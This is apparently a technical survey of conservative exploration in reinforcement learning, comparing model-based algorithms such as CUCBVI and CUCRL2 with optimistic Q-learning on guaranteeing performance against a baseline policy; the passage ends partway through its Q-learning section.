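# Conservative exploration with model-free Q-learning: can it guarantee performance against a baseline policy?

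## The problem: exploring without falling far below a known policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, uses trial and error to find which courses of action earn more reward. The effects of its actions are not known in advance, so the learner has to explore, and some of what it tries will turn out badly. A bad trial in a simulator wastes only computing time, but in a factory, a hospital or an online shop it costs money or does harm. These places usually have a procedure that already works. Conservative exploration is the study of learners that may depart from this procedure, the baseline policy, only as far as their expected performance stays, with high probability, above a fixed fraction of the baseline's.

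Researchers have built algorithms with this guarantee for learners that estimate a model of their environment. Q-learning, one of the oldest and most widely used reinforcement learning methods, doesn't estimate a model, and what it can guarantee is much less clear.

### Episodes, policies and values

The usual formal setting is an episodic Markov decision process (MDP) with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Taking action a in state s at step h earns a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, and the environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). Every episode begins in the same state s_1. The learner knows the sets of states and actions but not the transition probabilities.

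A policy π is a rule that fixes, for every state and step, which action to take or with what probability to take each. Its value J(π) is the expected total reward of one episode:

J(π) = E_π[ r_1(s_1, a_1) + r_2(s_2, a_2) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H) ]

It helps to have the same quantity for the middle of an episode. Q^π_h(s, a) is the expected reward from step h to the end if the learner takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation, in which the expectation runs over the next state s′ and over any randomness in π:

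Q^π_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[ Q^π_{h+1}(s′, π(s′)) ]

Q*_h(s, a) is the expected reward if the learner takes action a and then acts as well as possible. Its recursion has a maximum where the other has the action that π picks:

Q*_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Q*_{h+1}(s′, a′) ]

Both functions are zero after step H. The equation for Q* describes optimal behaviour and does not refer to any particular policy. Q-learning estimates Q* by keeping one number for each combination of state, action and step, which it adjusts slightly after every visit.

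Theorists score a learner by its regret, the summed difference between the best policy's value J* and the values of the policies π_1, …, π_K that it played:

Regret(K) = [J* − J(π_1)] + [J* − J(π_2)] + … + [J* − J(π_K)]

A learner that never leaves an imperfect baseline loses the same amount in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. A good learner's regret grows like √T, where T = KH is the total number of steps, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, proved that a version of Q-learning has regret of order √(H³SAT), up to logarithmic factors, which is within a factor of √H of the best possible.

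Jin and colleagues' version of Q-learning explores deliberately, by adding a bonus to the value estimates of actions it has seldom tried. Occasional random actions are not enough to achieve low regret. Jin and colleagues cite an MDP known as the combination lock, in which the learner receives a reward only after choosing one particular action H/2 times in a row. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until that happens by luck, which has a probability of at most A^(−H/2) per episode. With A = 2 actions and H = 40 steps, that is at most about one episode in a million. A learner therefore has to try unfamiliar actions deliberately to achieve low regret, which is a concern for anyone with a working system because those actions could perform far worse than the existing policy.

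### The constraint and the budget

The constraint comes from the theory of bandits. A bandit is a decision problem without states. In each round the learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a noisy reward. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that earns its money from clicks on a web page. Its manager suspects that another page would earn more, but the company cannot afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point. Earlier algorithms could guarantee an acceptable total only at some fixed future date, so the company could still run out of cash before then.

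Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, carried the idea over to MDPs. Write J_b for the baseline's value and α for the conservative level, the fraction of that value which the learner may lose. The product (1 − α)J_b is the floor. The cumulative constraint requires, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ, that

J(π_1) + J(π_2) + … + J(π_k) ≥ k(1 − α)J_b for every k = 1, 2, …, K

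Suppose the best policy has value 1, the baseline has value J_b = 0.8, and α = 0.1. The constraint then requires an average of at least 0.72 per episode. Each episode played with the baseline yields 0.8 in expectation, and the learner can use the surplus of 0.08 later. Wu and colleagues named this surplus the budget. After 100 baseline episodes, the budget is 8. An episode played with a policy that yields no reward uses 0.72 of it, so the learner can play 11 such episodes. The expected total after all 111 episodes is 80 and the constraint requires 79.92, so a twelfth episode without reward would violate it.

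Because the inequality must hold at every k, a learner with an empty budget cannot start with a worthless policy and make up the loss later. Building up the budget also adds regret. Compared with the best policy, the 100 baseline episodes lose 0.2 each, or 20 in total, while the 11 wasted episodes lose 11 in total. For bandits with random rewards, Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound that rules out a better worst-case guarantee even if the total only has to be sufficient at the end.

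Learners that explore without the constraint often violate it. Garcelon and colleagues simulated a stockroom with space for six items, where the baseline ordering rule earned an average of 0.565 per month and the best possible rule earned 0.603. A standard exploring learner fell below the required level in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. The baseline was already within 7 percent of optimal, so an unconstrained learner risked considerable losses while learning for a small eventual gain.

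Most of this work assumes that the learner knows J_b. This is a mild assumption, since a company that has run a policy for years has records of how it performed. Where J_b is uncertain, the learner can use an upper estimate in the constraint, which makes it more cautious.

A stricter requirement looks at each episode by itself. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, ask that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

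J(π_k) ≥ (1 − α)J_b for every k = 1, 2, …, K

(They write the floor as a given threshold γ, which means the same thing.) Any learner that satisfies this per-episode constraint also satisfies the cumulative one, because summing the per-episode inequalities gives the cumulative inequality. The converse is false. In the example, the 100 baseline episodes do not loosen the per-episode constraint, so the policy for episode 101 must still have a value of at least 0.72, the same as for episode 1. Current bandit research also uses the stricter form. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's.

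### Expected values and realised rewards

Both constraints concern values, which are expectations. An owner would rather have a guarantee about the rewards actually received. Garcelon and colleagues considered requiring that, at every moment, the rewards received so far amount to at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have received. They concluded that no learner can guarantee this, because even one that played the optimal policy from the start could fall short through an unlucky run of transitions and rewards. An allowance for bad luck would have to grow like the square root of the elapsed time, making the guarantee increasingly loose.

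In the running example, suppose the baseline earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its value is still 0.8. A learner that always plays the baseline has a 20 percent chance of falling below 0.72 in its first episode. After 100 episodes, its total still has about a 2 percent chance of being below the required 72. Exploration does not cause these failures, and no change to the learner would prevent them.

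The impossibility depends on the baseline's rewards being noisy. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) constrains realised rewards in bandits whose default arm gives a known, constant reward. Playing that arm adds a fixed amount to the total, so the learner can reliably rebuild its surplus. A baseline policy in an MDP will rarely give such predictable rewards.

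The sequence of policies π_1, π_2, … is random because a learner's choice of policy depends on the data it collects. Garcelon and colleagues hold fixed the policies that the learner actually chose, take the expected reward of each, and require the inequality to hold with high probability over the choices. The cumulative constraint therefore contains a sum of values J(π_j) and a probability 1 − δ. They do not average over all possible sequences because a learner sees only one run and cannot estimate that average from it.

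In the example, the cumulative constraint allows 11 worthless episodes in a row. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) start from this weakness in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They regard excessive exploration within individual episodes as a key obstacle to practical use, and they give each episode a separate exploration budget. Li and colleagues argue for the per-episode constraint on similar grounds, with the example of a robot that should not suffer damage while it learns to walk. However, the constraint does not guarantee that the robot avoids damage. If a policy earns 1 in nine episodes out of ten and breaks the robot's leg in the tenth, for a return of 0, its value is 0.9, well above the required 0.72. Because the constraint applies to a policy's average return, it can still allow individual bad episodes. It keeps the learner out of a harmful state only if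 the rewards reflect the harm and the policy would reach that state often enough to pull its value below 0.72.

In an MDP, unlike in a bandit, an action can look harmless when the learner takes it and still lead to a state from which no later action recovers good performance. In non-episodic tasks, this also interferes with saving budget, because a learner that returns to the baseline in a bad state will not immediately earn what the baseline normally earns. Episodes remove this budget problem because each one starts in s_1, but the learner must still judge a whole policy, over all H steps, before it commits to an episode.

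### Judging a policy before running it

At the start of episode k, the learner has a candidate policy π_k, a record of the k − 1 earlier episodes, and a budget. It may run the candidate if doing so will not make the budget negative. For example, if it has played the baseline five times and built up a budget of 0.4, the candidate needs a value of at least 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32. But the candidate's value, J(π_k), depends on unknown transition probabilities, and all of the learner's data come from other policies.

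Counterfactual estimation, also called off-policy evaluation, estimates one policy's value from data that other policies gathered. Here the estimate has to be pessimistic, meaning that with high probability it is no higher than the true value. If the learner can show that π_k is worth at least 0.35, it may play π_k. If it can only show 0.1, it plays the baseline again, even if π_k is actually worth 0.95. Loose estimates therefore don't compromise safety, but they increase regret because the learner plays the baseline for longer than it needs to.

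In a bandit, the learner can estimate an arm's reward from earlier pulls of that arm. An MDP has too many policies to evaluate each one this way. With ten states, two actions and five steps, there are 2^50 deterministic policies, or about 10^15. The learner will never run most of them, and will run many of the others only once. It must therefore use data from one policy to evaluate others, or it will rarely have enough evidence to justify changing policy.

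The learner could meet the constraint without estimating the value of new policies, but its regret would grow linearly. Rewards are never negative, so zero is a valid pessimistic estimate for every policy, and with a surplus of 8 units the learner can try any policies it likes for 11 episodes. In the long run, however, if it never credits a policy other than the baseline with more than zero, it can use such policies in at most one episode in ten, however good they are, because it takes nine episodes at 0.8 to bring an average of ten up to 0.72. It plays the baseline in the other nine, so its regret grows by at least 0.18 per episode on average. To combine the constraint with regret of order √T, the learner needs a way to establish that its new policies are worth more than zero, and a counterfactual estimate is the obvious candidate.

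### Two meanings of "model-free"

Model-based methods produce such estimates by fitting transition probabilities to all the data and using them to calculate what any policy would earn. Whether a model-free method can do the same depends partly on the meaning of "model-free", which authors use in two senses.

A method is model-free in the looser sense if it does not estimate the transition probabilities. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) uses the term this way. It also requires the method to be suited to function approximation, which uses a parametric function when a table would be too large.

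Jin and colleagues define "model-free" by memory use. Storing an MDP takes on the order of S²AH numbers, one for each state, action, step and possible next state. A method is model-free if its memory stays of a smaller order than this, no matter how many steps T it has run. Q-learning's table has SAH entries. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that makes 200,000 numbers, against 200 million for the transition probabilities. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this memory criterion. It describes model-free methods as those that do not estimate a model, then classifies algorithms by whether they need substantially less memory than the full model would, regardless of the number of samples.

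An algorithm that keeps all its past trajectories is model-free by the looser definition but not by the one based on memory. Its archive grows by H entries every episode, and in the example just given it passes 200 million entries after ten million episodes. Daoudi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their algorithm has to store its samples. A complete archive records which state followed which action, so one could estimate the transition probabilities from it at any time, even if the algorithm never does. Q-learning uses each transition once, to update a single number in its table, and then discards it. A conservative algorithm that works from an archive is therefore no evidence that Q-learning, which keeps only its table, can be conservative too.

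### How the question arose

Wu and colleagues (2016) hoped that others would extend their idea, perhaps as far as reinforcement learning. Garcelon and colleagues did so in 2020, using algorithms that relied on an estimated model for the counterfactual step. They noted that Jin and colleagues, among others, had meanwhile found efficient model-free ways to explore, and asked whether a model-free algorithm can be conservative and still achieve regret of order √T. *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang and colleagues, 2021) derives general bounds on how much budget a conservative learner needs, and also names model-free algorithms, such as Q-learning, as a direction to investigate.

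*Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (2021) later proposed a model-free algorithm that searches directly among policies and evaluates an untried policy by reweighting old trajectories. Daoudi and colleagues developed the same approach. They say that a provably good model is available only in restricted cases, such as MDPs small enough for a table or linear mixture MDPs, whose transition probabilities are an unknown weighted sum of known functions. Q-learning needs no model, and it can keep optimistic (upper) and pessimistic (lower) bounds that hold with high probability. But these are bounds on Q*, the value of acting optimally, and do not give the value of an arbitrary policy. Daoudi and colleagues conclude that the bounds make the conservative condition harder to check, which is why they did not build on Q-learning.

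They offer this as a remark, not a theorem. The remark combines a claim about what Q-learning's bounds measure with an assumption that the learner must evaluate a policy before running it. Even if the claim is right, the assumption may be too strong. In the example, a learner with 8 units saved can run any policies for 11 episodes without evaluating them first.

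## How model-based algorithms check a policy before running it

The transition probabilities for action a in state s are the same whichever policy chose the action, so data from one policy also help to predict what another policy would encounter. Model-based algorithms can therefore evaluate a policy before anyone has run it. They subtract an allowance for estimation error from the value that the model predicts, to keep the result pessimistic.

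### One episode of CUCBVI

Garcelon and colleagues based CUCBVI, their algorithm for episodic tasks, on UCB-VI, a standard exploration algorithm for MDPs small enough to represent in a table. CUCBVI assumes that the reward function and transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode, so r and P need no subscript h here.

The learner first counts. N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s, r̂(s, a) is the average reward it received, and P̂(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of those visits that led to s′. It then calculates two error margins, β_r and β_p. With high probability, the following inequalities hold for all states, actions and episodes, and for every function v with values between 0 and H:

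|r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| ≤ β_r(s, a)

|Σ_s′ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] v(s′)| ≤ β_p(s, a)

Both margins shrink in proportion to 1/√N(s, a). Their sum, b(s, a), is the bonus.

Next, the learner adds the bonus to the estimated rewards and computes the best policy, π_k, by backward induction. It picks the best action for each state at the last step, uses the resulting values to pick actions at the step before, and continues back to the first step. Because the bonus is largest for actions the learner has seldom tried, π_k tends to choose them. An ordinary exploring algorithm would now run π_k.

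CUCBVI evaluates π_k a second time, with the bonus subtracted. Write V^π_h(s) for the expected reward from step h to the end when the learner is in state s and follows π, so that J(π) = V^π_1(s_1). The pessimistic estimate L^π_h(s) comes from the recursion

L^π_h(s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) [ r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) L^π_{h+1}(s′) ]

which starts from L^π_{H+1} = 0. There is no maximum over actions, because π is already fixed. L^π_1(s_1) is the pessimistic estimate of J(π).

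Suppose a candidate policy has two steps. Its first action has earned no reward and has led to a good state on 90 percent of visits and a bad state on 10 percent. Its second action has earned an average of 0.95 in the good state and 0.10 in the bad one. Without any allowance for error, the candidate's estimated value is 0.865, better than the baseline's 0.8. Subtracting a bonus of 0.15 at the second step gives the two states pessimistic values of 0.80 and −0.05. With a bonus of 0.20 at the first step, the candidate's pessimistic estimate is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × (−0.05) − 0.20 = 0.515. Four times as much data would halve the bonuses and raise the estimate to 0.69.

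The learner now tests the cumulative constraint. It credits each past baseline episode with J_b and each exploratory episode, including the proposed one, with its pessimistic estimate, and asks whether

Σ_{exploratory l ≤ k} L^{π_l}_1(s_1) + (number of baseline episodes) × J_b ≥ k(1 − α)J_b

In the example with α = 0.1, the left side of the condition after two baseline episodes is 1.6 + 0.515 = 2.115. This is below the required 2.16, so the learner plays the baseline again. After three baseline episodes, the left side is 2.915, which exceeds the required 2.88, so the learner runs the candidate.

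The candidate's credit in later tests remains 0.515 even if its true value is 0.865, so the learner usually has more surplus than it has recorded. It could recalculate the credit for old policies as the model improves. Garcelon and colleagues do this in their experiments, but their regret proofs do not cover it. If J_b is unknown, the learner can get the upper estimate needed for the constraint by evaluating the baseline with the bonus added.

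The test enforces only the cumulative constraint. StepMix, a model-based algorithm by Li and colleagues, meets the per-episode constraint by mixing the candidate policy with the baseline.

### Why the estimate holds for every policy

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, where L^π and V^π are both zero. Suppose that L^π_{h+1} is at most V^π_{h+1} in every state. In the recursion for step h, the reward estimate minus β_r is at most the true reward. Replacing L^π_{h+1} with V^π_{h+1} cannot decrease the sum over next states, because the estimated probabilities are never negative. The second error bound applies to V^π_{h+1} because its values lie between 0 and H, so its average under P̂ minus β_p is at most its average under P. Therefore L^π_h(s) ≤ V^π_h(s) in every state, and the argument repeats back to step 1.

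The proof does not depend on how the learner chose π or on which policies collected the data. It works because β_p covers every possible v at once, including the value function of a policy the learner picks after looking at its data. Garcelon and colleagues get this from a bound on the total error of the estimated distribution:

Σ_s′ |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √(2S ln(3KSA/δ) / N(s, a))

Multiplying by H gives β_p. A margin for a single function v, fixed in advance, would not need the factor S inside the root, so being able to evaluate any policy widens the margin by a factor of about √S.

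These margins are wide in practice. With three states, two actions, two steps, 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, β_p is 2.04 after 100 visits, which is more than the highest total reward possible in an episode. β_p falls to the 0.20 used in the example after about 10,000 visits.

Daoudi and colleagues describe the same evaluation using a set of plausible MDPs, those whose rewards and transition probabilities are within the error margins. The set contains the true MDP with high probability, so π's lowest value across these MDPs is a pessimistic estimate of J(π). Subtracting the bonus gives a number that is no higher than this minimum, by the same induction, and doesn't require a search through the set.

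### How often CUCBVI plays the baseline

CUCBVI's regret is at most the regret of UCB-VI plus J* − J_b for each episode in which it plays the baseline. The proof therefore has to limit the number of baseline episodes. Consider the last one, and suppose that by then the learner has played m baseline episodes, counting this one, and n exploratory ones. The test has just failed, so the exploratory episodes must have used up the surplus:

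αJ_b(m + n) ≤ sum of (J_b − L^{π_l}_1(s_1)) over the exploratory episodes and the rejected candidate

Write Δ = J* − J_b for the baseline's gap to the best policy. Each term on the right is at most the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates for that policy, minus Δ. The differences shrink as data accumulate, and over n episodes they add up to at most c√n for some c that grows only logarithmically with K. Apart from a small term for the rejected candidate, this gives

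αJ_b m ≤ c√n − (Δ + αJ_b)n ≤ c² / [4(Δ + αJ_b)]

The last step holds because a square root minus a linear term has a maximum. After enough exploration, the new policies' pessimistic estimates are high enough to add to the budget, so the learner no longer needs the baseline.

With the constants filled in, Garcelon and colleagues bound the number of baseline episodes by

m ≤ [16H³ℓ + (200H⁵S²A + 128H⁵SA)ℓ²] / [4αJ_b(Δ + αJ_b)], where ℓ = ln(3KHSA/δ)

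This grows like the square of log K, much more slowly than √K, so in the long run the constraint hardly affects regret. Under this bound, tightening the constraint by halving a small α roughly doubles the number of baseline episodes, or quadruples it if the baseline is almost optimal. Yang and colleagues later improved the regret bounds and added lower bounds.

However, the bound is uninformative for realistic numbers of episodes. In an MDP with ten states, two actions and five steps, using the running example's values, it exceeds the total number of episodes K until K reaches about two trillion. The algorithm can perform far better than the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

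Garcelon and colleagues tried the method on a three-by-four grid with a goal, a pit, and a baseline that walks around the pit. With α = 0.05, unconstrained UCB-VI violated the constraint 83 percent of the time during the first 300 episodes.

### Tasks without resets

CUCRL2, the main algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues, is for tasks that run indefinitely. Like CUCBVI, it estimates a model, finds an optimistic policy, evaluates that policy pessimistically and tests the constraint. Each step is harder than in CUCBVI because there is no fixed starting state or episode length.

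In such tasks, a policy's long-run performance is its gain g, the average reward per step. Just after a switch, a policy's rewards can differ from its gain because the learner may be in an unusually good or bad state. The bias function h(s) measures how much the total reward from a start in s differs from the total implied by the gain alone. Over t steps, the policy's expected total reward can fall short of t × g by as much as the span of h, the difference between its largest and smallest values. The test must deduct this span for every change of policy.

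The deduction is large enough to matter. In the stockroom problem from the previous section, the baseline's gain is 0.565 and its span is 0.651. With α = 0.01, each step of the baseline adds 0.00565 to the surplus, so it takes about 115 steps to offset a deduction of 0.651 for one transition period.

The learner also doesn't know how long it will run a policy. UCRL2, the exploring algorithm that CUCRL2 builds on, keeps a policy until the number of visits to some state and action has doubled, which happens at a random time. Garcelon and colleagues therefore limit each run to at most one step longer than the previous one. If a candidate's pessimistic gain is below the floor, the test uses the run's maximum length. Otherwise, it gives the candidate no credit for the coming run, since a longer run could only help.

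Policies that move slowly between states create a further difficulty. UCRL2's regret depends on the diameter D, the expected time to travel between the two most distant states under the fastest policy for that trip. A pessimistic estimate must also hold for slow policies, so CUCRL2's bounds contain a worst-case diameter Υ, which uses the slowest policy instead. Υ is finite only if every policy eventually reaches every state. This is a strong assumption, whereas UCRL2 requires only that each state can be reached from every other under some policy.

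CUCRL2's regret is still of order √T, but the number of steps in which it follows the baseline can also grow like √T. By comparison, CUCBVI follows the baseline for a logarithmic number of episodes, and its bandit counterpart does so for a constant number of plays. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether the worst-case diameter is unavoidable.

### The stockroom experiment

Garcelon and colleagues ran CUCRL2 and UCRL2 on the stockroom problem for 70,000 steps, repeated the runs 100 times, and varied α. Monthly demand is uniformly random. Placing an order costs 4 plus 2 per item, storage costs 1 per item, and each sale brings in 8. The baseline policy has a target stock of four items.

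At first, CUCRL2 plays only the baseline, and its regret grows by 0.603 − 0.565 = 0.038 per step. Once it has enough surplus, it alternates between the baseline and exploratory policies. Eventually it behaves like UCRL2, and it gets there sooner when α is larger. UCRL2 learns faster because it explores freely from the start. However, it often violated the constraint in the first 15,000 steps, while CUCRL2 never did at any α.

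A harder test used a machine-maintenance problem with 121 states, a baseline gain of 0.82, an optimal gain of 0.89 and α = 0.001. UCRL2 violated the constraint 53 percent of the time in the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete breakdowns of the machine. CUCRL2 again had no violations.

The theorems do not fully explain these results. In the stockroom, a policy that never orders stays at zero stock once the shelves are empty and never reaches the other states, so Υ is infinite and the assumption behind CUCRL2's guarantee fails. The experiments also used simplified error margins, narrower than those in the proof. The results are good evidence that the test can work under less cautious settings than the theory requires, but only for two small problems with a strong baseline.

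### What a set of models must provide

The argument for CUCBVI shows what a model would have to provide outside the restricted cases Daoudi and colleagues allow. The set of plausible models must contain the true one throughout learning, or the pessimistic estimates could be too high. The set must also shrink quickly along the paths the learner takes, or the test would keep rejecting good policies. Finally, there must be a practical way to compute a lower bound on a given policy's value that holds for every model in the set.

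A table meets all these requirements when the learner can visit each state and action many times. The sum of 1/√N(s, a) over n steps is then at most of order √(SAn), and one pass of the recursion takes about S²AH operations. If states are camera images or exact positions, the learner rarely sees the same one twice. N(s, a) stays at zero or one, so the bonus remains larger than any possible return and the pessimistic estimate for a new policy is never better than zero. The learner must then keep returning to the baseline however much data it collects, as the previous section showed.

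To do better, the learner needs an assumption that makes visits to one state informative about others. In a linear mixture MDP, the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = θ_1 φ_1(s′ | s, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(s′ | s, a)

where the learner knows the functions φ_i but not the weights θ_i. The φ_i could be d simulators of a warehouse, each describing a different type of customer, with the real mix of customers unknown. Every transition, wherever it occurs, then gives information about the same d weights.

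For any function v, the expected value of v(s′) is a weighted sum of the d simulators' predictions, so the learner can estimate the weights by linear regression. The regression gives an ellipsoid that contains the true weights with high probability. Bounding the error in the weights also bounds the error for every v, and hence for every policy. The learner could keep CUCBVI's recursion, replace the table of transition frequencies with the estimated weights, and calculate the bonus from the ellipsoid.

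In a footnote, Daoudi and colleagues note that nobody had published a conservative algorithm for linear mixture MDPs, but they expect the extension to be possible. No such algorithm seems to have appeared since. The outline above suggests that they are right, though a conservative version might need a second regression. Regression algorithms for these MDPs commonly use the optimistic value function as v when they fit the weights. This makes the ellipsoid narrow in the directions that matter for optimistic estimates, but not necessarily in those that matter for pessimistic ones.

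The closest result is in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023), which also assumes a linear mixture MDP but has a different constraint, requiring the cost of every transition to stay below a limit. An action counts as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a violation. The paper does not use the related linear MDP, whose transitions are linear in known features of state and action, because there any state can eventually lead to any other, so no algorithm could be sure of avoiding unsafe states. A constraint on expected return does not have this problem. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) handles per-episode limits on expected returns with linear function approximation. In each episode, its learner runs either a safe policy or one chosen using optimistic and pessimistic estimates.

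### Models of continuous systems

Since Daoudi and colleagues wrote, researchers have proved guarantees for a much larger class of models. These apply to systems with continuous states, such as robots, in which the next state is

s′ = f(s, a) + noise

for an unknown function f. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function from noisy observations. For every state and action it gives a prediction μ(s, a) and a standard deviation σ(s, a), which is small near past data and large far away from them.

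To turn these into an error bound, one must assume that f is regular enough. The user picks a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The kernel defines a space of functions and a norm that is larger for less regular ones. If the norm of each component of f is at most a known number B, then with high probability

|f_j(s, a) − μ_{n,j}(s, a)| ≤ β_n σ_{n,j}(s, a)

for every state, action, component j and episode n. The factor β_n depends on B and on how much the data could reveal about f. The functions that satisfy the inequality form a set of plausible models, like the set of MDPs in CUCBVI, but one that also covers states the learner has never visited.

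*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to test candidate policies before running them. It requires a policy's expected cost to stay below a limit d in every episode. If the cost of each step is 1 − r(s, a) and the limit is d = H − (1 − α)J_b, this requirement is the per-episode constraint of conservative exploration.

Finding the worst model in the set is intractable for continuous systems. Vignola and colleagues instead draw M random functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts and trim them to fit the error bounds as data arrive. If M is large enough, at least one of the functions is close to f with high probability. The learner considers only policies whose cost is below a slightly reduced limit under all M functions, so these policies also satisfy the original limit in the real system.

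The number of samples the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, with B² and with φ, a quantity that is larger when the samples have to be closer to f. With B = 2, φ = 3 and a failure probability of 5 percent, one dimension requires 444 samples and four dimensions require about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but their theorem does not cover the smaller number.

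Their safety theorem also assumes Gaussian noise and at least one policy that satisfies the limit, with some margin, under every model that is plausible at the start. The second assumption is stronger than knowing J_b. For example, a company may know from its records that its baseline earns 0.8 in the real environment. If the floor is 0.72, the theorem still requires a policy that earns clearly more than 0.72 in all the initial models. CUCBVI can start without knowing the transitions because it can always fall back on the baseline, whose value is known.

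With further smoothness conditions, the algorithm stops after finitely many episodes and returns a policy that is nearly optimal among those the learner can reach from its initial safe policies by a continuous series of safe changes. The theorem does not bound the regret during learning.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) do bound the cumulative regret. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious prior policy, which serves as the baseline. While running an exploratory policy, SOOPER adds the costs so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following the prior policy. If the total reaches the limit, it switches to the prior policy.

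CUCBVI needs a pessimistic estimate for each new candidate policy, whereas SOOPER needs one only for the prior policy, which is fixed in advance, because the learner can stop following the exploratory policy in time, whatever that policy would have done later in the episode. However, the prior policy must be able to take over from states it might never have reached by itself, so its value from the starting state is not enough. SOOPER uses a model to estimate the prior policy's cost from these other states. It adds a penalty proportional to σ to the cost of each step and computes the expected total under the predictions μ, much as CUCBVI subtracts a bonus from the rewards.

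Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER satisfies the limit in every episode with high probability. They assume Gaussian noise, a known bound B, and dynamics, rewards and costs that change at no more than a known rate as the state and action change. The prior policy must satisfy the limit under every initially plausible model, and its cost from every state must meet a further condition. The regret over N episodes is of order Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much the learner can still discover about f. The regret is sublinear only if Γ^(7/2) grows more slowly than √N, which depends on the kernel.

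Related work in control theory applies Gaussian processes to limits on the system's state, such as a minimum distance from a wall. These limits are stricter than a floor on expected return, and they need different ways to recover from bad situations:

- *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) deals with tasks without resets. The learner must always be able to return to a known safe set of states, although it need not actually go back. This replaces CUCRL2's assumption that every policy reaches every state.
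- *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) uses a filter that lets through only actions it can certify as safe. When there are none, the learner explores to regain a certified action before it leaves the safe region. The guarantee requires a sufficiently high sampling rate.
- *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) addresses the computing cost of large datasets with an approximate Gaussian process that still has uniform error bounds. Its learner heads for regions with a large σ while keeping to the safety limits.

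Provable models therefore still exist only in restricted cases, but these now include some continuous systems as well as finite tables and mixtures of known models. A continuous system can qualify if someone can choose a suitable kernel and justify a value for B before learning begins. Vignola and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without one nobody can certify a policy as safe in an unknown system.

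For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same data, and use the disagreement between the networks to measure uncertainty. No comparable proof exists that the true dynamics lie within the range of the networks' predictions. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions agree, and the estimate is wrong without being pessimistic.

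The experimental results are still encouraging. On a remote-controlled race car that had to avoid a row of tyres, SOOPER kept within the cost limit in five training runs and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward. In tests by Vignola and colleagues on a similar car, constraining the whole ensemble kept the car within the limit throughout, while constraining only the ensemble's average prediction led to higher costs during training. In two simulated balancing tasks with Gaussian processes, checking only the average prediction led to constraint violations.

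## Why Q-learning's bounds do not give the value of an arbitrary policy

Q-learning's table estimates only Q*, the value of acting optimally. Some versions of the algorithm keep both an upper and a lower bound on Q*. Daoudi and colleagues were right to reject the lower bound as a substitute for CUCBVI's pessimistic estimate for arbitrary policies, as a small example shows, although the bound does certify one particular policy.

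### How optimistic Q-learning works

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues keeps an upper estimate U_h(s, a) of Q*_h(s, a) for every state, action and step, along with a count of visits. All entries start at H, the highest total reward that an episode can bring. In state s at step h, the learner takes the action with the largest entry. Suppose that this is the t-th time it has taken action a there, and that the environment moves to s′. The learner then changes a single entry:

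U_h(s, a) ← (1 − η_t) U_h(s, a) + η_t [ r_h(s, a) + U_{h+1}(s′) + β_t ]

η_t = (H + 1)/(H + t)

β_t = c √(H³ℓ/t), where ℓ = ln(SAT/δ)

U_{h+1}(s′), written without an action, is the largest entry currently in the table for the next state s′, capped at H. The bracket is therefore the reward plus this capped value plus a bonus β_t. The step size η_t determines how far the entry moves towards this target. Jin and colleagues leave the constant c unspecified.

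At the first visit η_1 = 1, so the target replaces the starting value H. After that, η_t is roughly H/t, which is larger than the 1/t of a plain average. Early targets are poor because they contain next-state values still close to H, and a plain average would give them as much weight as later ones. With H = 10, the latest 100 of 1,000 visits carry 68 percent of the weight under η_t, compared with 10 percent in a plain average. Jin and colleagues call this choice crucial for avoiding regret that grows exponentially with H. Larger steps, such as 1/√t, would put too much weight on the most recent visits and make the estimates noisy.

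With ten states, two actions, a million episodes of five steps each, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, the bonus stays above 5, the highest possible return, for the first 107 visits to an entry. It takes about 270,000 visits to fall to 0.1.

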